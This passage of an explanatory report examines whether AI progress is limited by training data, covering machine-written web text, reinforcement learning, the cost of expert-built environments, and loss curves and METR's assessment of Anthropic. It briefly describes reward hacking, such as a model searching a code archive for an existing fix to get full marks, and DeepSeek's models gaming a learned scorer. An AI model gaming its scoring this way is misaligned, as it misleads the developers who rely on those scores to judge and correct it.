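| Visokay and colleagues | All languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English, with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
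| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mainly AI-generated | Early 2025 to early 2026 | About half |

The shares are higher for new pages than for the web as a whole because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Most of these studies count pages that a person wrote and a model edited, so the shares of fully machine-written text are smaller than those in the table.

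All of them rely on detectors, programs that estimate from patterns in the wording whether a model wrote a text. Detectors miss some machine-written pages and wrongly flag some human ones. Researchers can correct for both:

True share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector flags 10% of pages, wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages and catches 60% of machine-written ones, the true share of machine-written pages is (10% − 1%) / (60% − 1%), or about 15%. The false alarm rate is fairly easy to measure because people wrote nearly all pages from before ChatGPT. The detection rate is harder to measure because researchers have to assume that their test examples resemble the machine-written text on the web.

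Pew and Visokay both used the detector Open Pangram, but Pew reports the flagged share without correcting for machine-written pages the detector misses. That can't easily explain the whole difference between Pew's 10% and Visokay's 33% for English pages, because the detector would have to miss about 70% of machine-written pages. The studies also counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other clutter, then included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Pew's figure is probably too low, but Visokay's depends on an uncertain estimate of how much the detector misses.

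Detectors are much less reliable for a single page than for the web as a whole, so a developer can't rely on one to remove every machine-written page. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that Open Pangram and a commercial detector from the same company gave the same label to 96% of pages, but because both label most pages as human, they would match on about 90% by chance. Another detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of machine-written text in languages other than English.

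Machine-written text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. It was on 27.5% of pages from sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6% of pages from the best-connected sites.

Dolezal and colleagues found evidence that AI text makes the web less varied in meaning and more positive in tone, but no significant evidence that it makes the web less accurate. The loss of variety is worrying because model collapse also begins that way.

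### How real training differs from the experiments

Developers don't replace their old text with the latest model's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta's training sets grew more than tenfold between the first Llama and Llama 3, presumably with human- and machine-written text accumulating together. Old crawls are still available, and Visokay's estimates imply that if a developer combined every crawl from January 2019 to August 2026, only about 6% of the pages would contain machine-written text. Removing repeated copies of old pages would raise that share.

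Machine-written text on the web is also better than the raw output in the experiments, or at least more varied. It comes from many models, and people choose what to publish and often edit it. Developers then filter the pages. Filters that favour well-known and educational sites should remove a lot of machine-written text, though automatic graders may let fluent machine-written pages through.

Reliable news sites are more likely than others to refuse AI crawlers, so a larger share of the pages that crawlers can collect comes from obscure sites, where machine-written text is most common. Developers also need new pages to cover recent events and new software, which old crawls don't include, and perhaps a third to a half of new pages contain machine-written text. Machine-written text is therefore more a problem for coverage than for quantity. If developers could identify and discard the 24% of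 pages that contain it, training sets growing at the historical rate would use up the stock less than four months earlier.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) finds that a model can safely train on only a limited amount of synthetic data, and that the limit depends on the task. Nobody has published a measurement of this limit for a leading language model.

None of these studies tested a leading commercial model for collapse either. Such models have become much more capable while the share of machine-written pages rose from about 2% to 24%, which is good evidence against severe collapse. It is weaker evidence against the early stage, in which models lose rare facts and unusual ways of writing, because most tests check whether a model gets the right answer, and a model could improve at that while its writing became more uniform. Developers could check for this by measuring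 how well each new model predicts unusual human writing from before 2022 that they kept out of training.

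## Can trial and error and paid experts supply the missing data?

Reinforcement learning gives developers another source of training data, the model's own scored attempts at tasks. It takes far less human text than pretraining, and in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, models have produced results that no one had written before. For most other work, experts have to build the tasks and decide how to score them. A model that masters one kind of task also often gets only slightly better at others.

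### Learning from two successes in 100 attempts

Suppose a developer asks a fairly weak model how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The developer has the answer, 266, but no written solution.

1. The model writes 100 attempts, which differ because it picks tokens partly at random. Many attempts subtract the multiples of 2, 3 and 5, add back the numbers they subtracted twice, and stop at 299. Two attempts also notice that this leaves the 33 multiples of 30 in the count, and they reach 266.
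2. A program compares each final answer with 266 and gives a score of 1 or 0.
3. The program works out how much better each attempt was than the average. In the method described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this is the score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so a right attempt gets (1 − 0.02)/0.14 = 7 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.02)/0.14 = −0.14.
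4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the two right attempts more likely and those in the other 98 slightly less likely. Next time, the model might succeed three or four times in 100.

If the model never solves the problem, every score is 0 and so is the average, so the scores don't indicate which way to move the parameters. The same happens if the model always succeeds.

A model may learn nothing from a problem it can solve if it makes too few attempts. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question, and a model that succeeds 2% of the time has only a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. With 128 attempts, the chance is 92%. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, and several wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time. One suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

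When a task is too hard for a model to learn by trial and error, developers can start with easier tasks, which may improve the model enough that it begins to solve the hard one. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks that it couldn't do before, however long it was given to think. Developers can also show the model how to do the task. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. The model almost never completed an experiment, and extensive reinforcement learning didn't help. After they trained it on expert demonstrations, it succeeded 18% of the time, and reinforcement learning then added 20 percentage points.

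Trial and error uses little human text but a lot of compute. Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, estimates that a model learns about one bit from each attempt, though an attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 2% success rate, the average is 0.14 bits.

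### AlphaZero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games. It was given only the rules and played against itself, starting with random moves (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

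Chess suits trial and error unusually well. Some games between random players end in a win, so a program can learn from the start, and if it plays itself, it always has an opponent of its own strength. A language model that chose tokens at random would practically never solve a maths problem, so language models need pretraining to get their first few successes.

DeepSeek pretrained a model on 14.8 trillion tokens, then used reinforcement learning alone, without any worked solutions, to train it into a version called R1-Zero. The model made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

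The questions contained very little text. DeepSeek lists about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The maths questions average 122 tokens, for a total of about 3 million, compared with trillions for pretraining. But *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which enabled the model to produce plausible solutions. Reinforcement learning got much more out of that text but still depended on it.

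### Proofs that nobody had written

DeepSeek left proofs out of its maths questions because they are hard to check automatically. Developers can avoid this problem by using a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

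Progress since then has been very fast. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Models have also settled questions that mathematicians could not. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with Lean versions, according to *I've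 been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

No model could have copied these proofs from its training text, because nobody had written them. They are strong evidence that, in mathematics at least, the level of human writing doesn't limit what a model can do. They don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, since better pretraining and more computation on each problem presumably helped too. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person must still check that the statement means what mathematicians intended.

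### What the experts make

Few jobs have an automatic checker like Lean, so developers pay people to build training environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring, usually with software for the model to work in. Barber and Denain describe a typical one, a copy of a spreadsheet program. The model might have to turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region, which a program then compares with a reference table. A single copy can support hundreds of such tasks.

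Builders of programming environments can use work that people have already done. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that data companies buy other firms' code archives, including records of bugs and how engineers fixed them. A developer can give a model the code from before a fix and test whether the model repairs the bug.

Other tasks have no single right answer, so experts write a scoring guide. To train a model to make slide decks, a data company might hire management consultants and designers to say what makes a deck good. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) profiles Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks models questions based on her own cases and grades the answers with a guide that she and other doctors wrote. For a question about a child's fever, such a guide might give points for asking the child's age and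 for listing the signs that need urgent care, and deduct points for causing needless alarm.

Experts also write complete solutions. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI has paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. These show the steps that a finished spreadsheet leaves out. But *The data black hole at the center of AI* says that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts to write examples and scoring guides and explain their reasoning.

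### What the tasks cost

Companies rarely publish what they spend, so most of the figures come from interviews and press reports:

- **One task:** usually $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees. Complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000.
- **A copy of a website:** about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis, which reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. An accurate copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.
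- **One developer:** Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, The Information reported in September 2025.
- **Chinese developers:** the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* points out that this covers all data services and that nobody has published a separate figure for environments.
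- **The whole market:** at least $17 billion, according to a PitchBook analyst whom Gold cites, though she doesn't say whether this means annual revenue.

If Anthropic spent the whole $1 billion on tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, it would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. DeepSeek's four reasoning sets together held about 80,000 questions, most of them much simpler than these tasks.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay thousands of dollars for a task because training on it costs about as much. They assume that an attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, that the model makes 64 attempts, and that the developer uses the task in five training runs:

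500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts × 5 runs = $2,400

They sell environments, so they benefit if developers agree. They also attribute the figure of 64 attempts to DeepSeek's training run, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16, which would reduce the total to $600. Still, the basic argument is sound, because a developer who spends hundreds of dollars on compute for a badly made task gets little for it.

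Money doesn't seem to be the main constraint yet. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026, far more than any reported budget for environments. Developers can also share costs, since data companies sell many environments to several customers and charge four or five times as much for exclusive use.

### Is there enough expert talent?

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits how fast companies can build them. His company trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Designing tasks for this training requires people who are very good at such attacks, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He says anyone who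 tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

One founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed disagreed, saying that finding experts isn't that hard but managing them and checking their work is. Both may be right about their own fields, since there are far more accountants than elite hackers. Another interviewee worried about contractors who use a language model to do the work they are supposed to do themselves.

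Checking takes a long time because models exploit mistakes in the scoring, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. In a programming task, for instance, a model might search the code archive for a later version that already contains the fix. It would then get full marks and learn to look for answers instead of repairing code. Interviewees said closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing.

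### Silver and Sutton's case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think developers should depend much less on people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI systems have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data that can improve a strong model. They also argue that any fixed procedure for making synthetic data will fall behind as models improve. They say developers need a source of data that gets better as the model does, such as the model's own experience.

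Silver and Sutton also want scores to come from results instead of opinions. If experts score an AI health adviser's advice, the adviser can't learn anything the experts fail to appreciate. Scoring it on the user's sleep and resting heart rate would let it learn things the experts had missed. They imagine a system trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events by spirits. People got beyond such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems must do the same.

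The main difficulty with this proposal is slow feedback. AlphaZero could play an enormous number of games in four hours, but a score based on six months of heart-rate readings takes six months to arrive. To compare 64 pieces of advice, a developer would also need at least 64 similar users, and some of them would get bad advice.

In August 2026, Sutton went further and called synthetic data "just a big mistake" while speaking with his colleague Khurram Javed on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argued that the world is vastly more complicated than any simulation of it, particularly because it contains other people's minds, and that human expertise remains the bottleneck because somebody has to decide which synthetic data to make. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Experts would have to work out what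 data to generate for it, he said, but a drone that could learn from experience would get the data by flying.

Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, replied that a developer can compare datasets by seeing which one lowers a model's loss more. That is true, but someone still has to produce the datasets and choose the test. She also pointed out that several newer self-driving car companies trained mostly in simulation and then adjusted their systems to real roads. Javed answered that engineers had to discover where each simulation was wrong and correct it by hand. He would rather AI systems learn their own simulators from experience and correct them as they go. His answer is a good argument about how much work simulations require, but it also implies that an imperfect simulation can be useful.

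The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix … is 'a big mistake'* says Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where a computer can check answers. The line between experience and synthetic data is also less clear than he suggests. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes reinforcement learning as a way to make synthetic data, in which developers use compute to find attempts that pass a check. AlphaProof's 100 million proofs fit that description, yet Silver and Sutton present them as a success for experience. Sutton's criticism applies better to copies of office software, which people have to design and which leave out most of what happens in an office. Still, "a big mistake" is too strong, because training on rewritten human text also works in many experiments.

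Others defend learning from people as a starting point. Patel argues that models needed the knowledge they gained in pretraining before reinforcement learning could take them to gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agrees that prior knowledge and learning needn't conflict. According to Patel, Sutton thinks the deeper problem is that language models can't learn on the job. If they could, ordinary use would supply some of the experience that developers now pay experts to simulate.

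### Work that is hard to score

Andrew Ho left OpenAI in 2026 to sell specialised datasets. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he thinks most work depends too much on context to turn easily into a scored task. Even a recording of an expert doing a job well shows only one good way to do it. For example, the record of a successful negotiation doesn't show whether a lower opening offer would have got a better price or ended the talks.

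A developer can train another model to do the scoring, but this method has limits. DeepSeek used such a model to judge general helpfulness and found that longer training against it could lead to reward hacking, so it used those scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage. *DeepSeek-R1* gives writing as an example of a task that is hard to score reliably.

Programming has a milder version of this problem. Automatic tests can show that code works, but some programs that pass the same tests are much easier to maintain than others. Barber and Denain report that when good examples are easier to get than reliable scores, developers may train the model to imitate the examples. This can teach a skill, but it gives the model less opportunity to become better than the people who wrote the examples.

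Models may become increasingly uneven as a result. Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher also quoted by The Decoder, argues that models keep improving at programming and advanced mathematics while their writing and simple logic stagnate or get worse, though he is only about 40% confident in this. Ho gives a more concrete example from bioinformatics, where GPT-5.6 Sol completed only about 30% of complex analyses.

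### Do skills carry over to other tasks?

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested it in all five:

| Training environment | Score there before | Score there after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| Questions with a search engine | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
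| Crafting objects in a text game | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| Household tasks | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| Moving around a grid | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

The model gained about 41 points on average in the environment where it trained, but only 3 in the others. Training in several environments produced good results in all of them, but this doesn't show whether the gains would carry over to environments the model hadn't practised in.

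Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that training a model in one environment often made it worse in others. Training on household tasks raised their model's success at those tasks by 47 percentage points but lowered its success at online shopping from 34.4% to 15.2%. When they added irrelevant details to the household descriptions, such as the colour of a wall, shopping success fell only to 23.8%, perhaps because the model learned to rely less on the particular form of the household tasks.

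*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) got more encouraging results by training a larger model to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands. The model's score rose by 14.2 points on terminals, 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on the use of other software tools. These scores measure how well the model predicts what a system will do, not whether it can complete a job. General knowledge of how computer systems react may carry over better than habits suited to one task.

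*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, finds that skills transfer well among mathematics, code and science, and attributes this to the large amount of pretraining text on these subjects. If that explanation is right, skills learned through reinforcement learning may transfer least to subjects where data are already scarce.

All three experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, which also train on a far wider range of tasks. But Chetan Rane of Scale AI, a large data company that supplies the leading AI companies, also sees limits. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that some generalisation happens but "there are fundamental limitations".

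The number of tasks developers have to buy depends largely on how well skills carry over. If nothing carried over and each skill took 26,000 tasks, as many as DeepSeek used for mathematics, a skill would cost $26 million at $1,000 a task. Ho expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on data in the coming years, and $100 billion would pay for about 3,800 skills. If a task takes an expert ten hours to write and check, each skill would also take 130 experts a full year. An AI company might struggle to find 130 of the world's best hackers, though it could easily find that many accountants.

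## Has a shortage of data slowed AI progress so far?

By most measures, AI has improved faster since 2024 than before, so a shortage of data hasn't slowed progress overall. But pretraining, the stage that depends most on human text, improved very little at OpenAI between early 2023 and late 2025. A lack of text may have contributed, though OpenAI's choices about which models to build probably explain more of it.

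### What each side expected

People who expected trouble in 2024 and 2025 had different reasons. Sutskever and Besiroglu warned that developers would run short of text. The scientist Gary Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that more text wouldn't help enough even if developers could get it. Marcus had said since 2022 that scaling laws are only observed regularities that might stop holding, and that predicting words isn't the same as understanding them. By February 2025, he thought "pure scaling" (adding ever more data and chips) had failed.

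Marcus also doubted the industry's new approach of letting models reason for longer before answering. He thought it would help mainly in mathematics and code, where developers can generate large amounts of checked data. He expected "a major correction, possibly soon".

On the other side, Altman and Raphael expected machine-made data to make up for the shortage, and Villalobos and colleagues concluded in their 2024 forecast that developers would probably overcome it. Musk was on both sides, predicting in 2024 that an AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025, then saying in January 2025 that the human data had already run out.

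### GPT-4.5 and the returns to pretraining

Some of Marcus's evidence came from people who stood to gain from AI's success. In November 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Soon afterwards, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged a debate about whether scaling had hit a wall and called some scepticism healthy. Marcus also pointed to xAI's Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 but still made occasional mistakes in basic maths and spelling. None of this shows that a shortage of text caused any slowdown, and neither Andreessen nor Nadella gave a measurement in the remarks Marcus quotes.

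OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about a week after Marcus's article. It was larger than the company's earlier models, and it became a common example of disappointing returns from pretraining.

Progress looks better in the loss figures OpenAI published in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out data before reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, which means they gave the right token a geometric mean probability of 37% and 40%, respectively.

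The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the rest of the chart in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. There was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the exception. Its larger training run produced a much better predictor, with a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. The next models went back to roughly GPT-4's level, evidently because OpenAI didn't think the improvement was worth the cost of running such a large model.

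Then pretraining started to improve quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, or an average probability of 47%. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining never stopped working.

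There are some problems with these measurements:

- The held-out data come from OpenAI's own codebase. A developer could lower this loss by adding more code to the training mixture, without making the model any better at predicting ordinary prose, so the figures are weak evidence about the supply of prose.
- The held-out set is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this.
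- OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer, an equally good model would have about 5% more loss per token, so GPT-4's 0.91 would become 0.96. Some of the flat stretch could therefore hide real improvement. The change in 2024 can't explain the fall in 2026, however.

### Would a lack of text produce a flat line?

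A shortage of text should gradually slow the fall in loss, not stop it. The table shows how much the loss falls when a developer starts with a compute-optimal model and adds compute, using the Chinchilla formula with both exponents set to one third. The figures cover only the loss above E, the minimum that even a perfect predictor would have. With no new text, all the extra compute goes into parameters.

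| Increase in compute | Fall with plentiful text | Fall with no new text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 32% | 27% |
| 100 times | 54% | 39% |
| 1,000 times | 68% | 45% |

Having no new text makes only a small difference for the first tenfold increase, so one good or disappointing training run can't show whether a developer is short of text.

The table also suggests that a lack of text wasn't the main reason for the flat stretch at OpenAI. If the company had spent ten times as much compute on pretraining GPT-5.2 as on GPT-4, the loss should have fallen substantially even without new text, as it did for GPT-4.5. More likely, OpenAI kept its main models small enough to run cheaply and used much of its extra compute for reinforcement learning.

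A shortage could still have influenced that choice. As text gets scarcer, each further increase in pretraining compute helps less, which makes reinforcement learning a better use of the money. OpenAI hasn't said whether it considered this. It attributes the improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI systems that helped with the research. That explanation leaves open whether it also found more text, generated some, or learned to use existing text better.

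### How fast models have improved overall

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but that growth doesn't measure how much the models have improved. The most widely used measure of improvement is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning.

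Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. The first reasoning models came five months later, so either the estimated date is slightly wrong or something else also helped. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

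One of those three is the time horizon calculated by METR, an independent evaluation organisation. It measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon is growing by a factor of about 10 a year, up from about 3 before 2024, and attributes the faster growth to the scaling up of reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase is about twice as many doublings as a threefold one, so this pace has also roughly doubled.

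These tests favour tasks that a program can score, which are also the tasks for which developers can most easily make training data. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the tests with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks at work than the test results suggest. He also finds that at OpenAI, the length of task they complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than test-based forecasts implied. Benchmark scores can therefore rise quickly while a shortage of training data for messier work still holds models back there. But real projects are also harder in other ways, so missing data may not be the cause of the gap.

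### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal records, including training compute and test results for unreleased models. They measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI, and compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

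Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and says that other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

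METR's estimate depends considerably on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was slow partly because good text was scarce, part of the later acceleration was a recovery.

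A pseudonymous writer offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the public ECI, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Anthropic may have been getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. The writer points out that if reinforcement learning had caused one doubling and AI research assistants another, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they originally did, and they aren't. This is a serious objection to METR's 80%, but it hardly matters for the question of data, because on either explanation the extra progress came from something other than more human text.

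METR also looked for obstacles, including a lack of data, that might stop further progress over the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of significant ones. This is the most direct statement any outside organisation has made about a leading company's data supply, but METR isn't confident in it because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it learned more.

Outsiders can't check the estimate either. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. So deciding how much of the assessment to believe takes a lot of guesswork, the economics writer Noah Smith notes in Noahpinion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that several of the models behind the estimate are also unreleased.

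### Why fast progress doesn't show that data were plentiful

AI progress depends on several things, so a data shortage can slow one of them even while overall progress speeds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pretraining adds 6 points a year to a model's ECI score and reinforcement learning adds 8, for a record gain of 14 points. If more good text would have let pretraining add 9 points, the shortage slowed progress by 3 points a year, but someone who looked only at the record total would miss this.

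Tom Davidson of Forethought relies on this argument when he says that new techniques made up for scarce text in 2025. He also says that limits on the quantity and quality of text are already reducing what developers gain from larger pretraining runs. The reasoning is sound, but he mentions 2025 only as an analogy and doesn't estimate how much progress was lost. OpenAI's loss curve fits his account of that year, but it would also fit if the company had enough text and preferred cheaper models.

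Marcus's claims have held up less well. He was right that the industry would have to rely on more than larger pretraining runs, and that checked data would help most in mathematics and code. But a model that proves open conjectures goes far beyond the "mild improvements" he saw in early 2025, and pretraining is now improving faster than when he declared that scaling had failed.

### Better data or better algorithms?

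Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a model needs to reach a given score. If a developer removes advertising copy from its training set and reaches the old score with a third of the compute, that counts as a threefold gain in efficiency, even though no algorithm has changed. Davidson thinks a large fraction of measured algorithmic progress may come from better data.

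Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of model design and training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model design and a public text collection typical of that year. They then trained different combinations, such as an old design on new text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the training text varied, comparing losses would have been unfair, so they tested the models on ten relatively easy sets of questions.

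Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han divide the first factor by the second and describe the gain from data as 3.24 times as large. Since the two gains multiply, it's fairer to count doublings. Better data doubled efficiency about 3.6 times and better models about 1.9 times, so data accounted for roughly two thirds of the improvement.

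Nearly all of that came from better text rather than more text. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens. The 2019 collection, which contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, already had about 9 billion, so there was no shortage of text at this scale. Later collections improved quality by drawing on the whole web and using programs trained to pick out the most useful pages.

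It's uncertain how far this applies to leading models. Training Grok 4 took about 50 million times as much compute as training the largest models in the experiment. Patel and Han suggest that small models gain more from careful data selection because they have little room for anything useless, while large models can take in more poor text without harm. Many advances in model design made large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments on small models can't measure. The test questions may also exaggerate the value of data, because filters that favour educational pages select text that resembles the questions.

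The speed with which open models catch up is only weak evidence that progress has come mainly from data rather than secret algorithms. If secret algorithms were the main source, one might expect companies without them to fall further behind, whereas data spread more easily because several companies buy from the same vendors and can train on a stronger model's answers. But algorithms also spread, through published papers and researchers who change jobs. And a company that trains on a stronger model's answers copies some of that model's skill, whether the skill came from data or from algorithms.

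Microsoft's MAI-2 shows how hard it is to separate the effect of data from those of algorithms and compute, although here a company, not an open model, is catching up with another company. Its loss on OpenAI's test set is 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could have achieved this with similar data, similar algorithms or more compute, and the score alone can't distinguish between them. To do that, someone would have to train one company's model design on another company's text, as Patel and Han did with public designs and text.

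### What developers haven't published

OpenAI's chart shows loss by date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would show whether each increase in compute now reduces loss by less than it used to. Identifying the cause of any slowdown would also require knowing how many distinct tokens each model trained on, how many times it trained on them, and how many were machine-generated. Separate losses for prose, code and languages other than English would show whether a shortage affects only some kinds of text.

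*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) published Anthropic's own pretraining loss curve, which also falls over time, and remarked that companies rarely share such data. But Anthropic still keeps the causes secret. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals from METR's assessment, saying that revealing what drives the acceleration would give others "a roadmap" to go faster.

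Some of the missing figures exist. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it examined, which includes Anthropic's historical records of improvements in data efficiency. Those records might show how much of the company's progress came from using its data better, but Anthropic hasn't made them public.

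## Could a shortage of data hold back more advanced AI?

If AI systems become able to do AI research, they could speed up their own improvement, even without more chips. A lack of data could delay that, because people have recorded little of what good researchers do. Once AI systems can do the research, there is less reason to think a lack of data would stop AI from accelerating. It could still hold AI back in physical work and in jobs where results take years to appear.

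### What is a software intelligence explosion?

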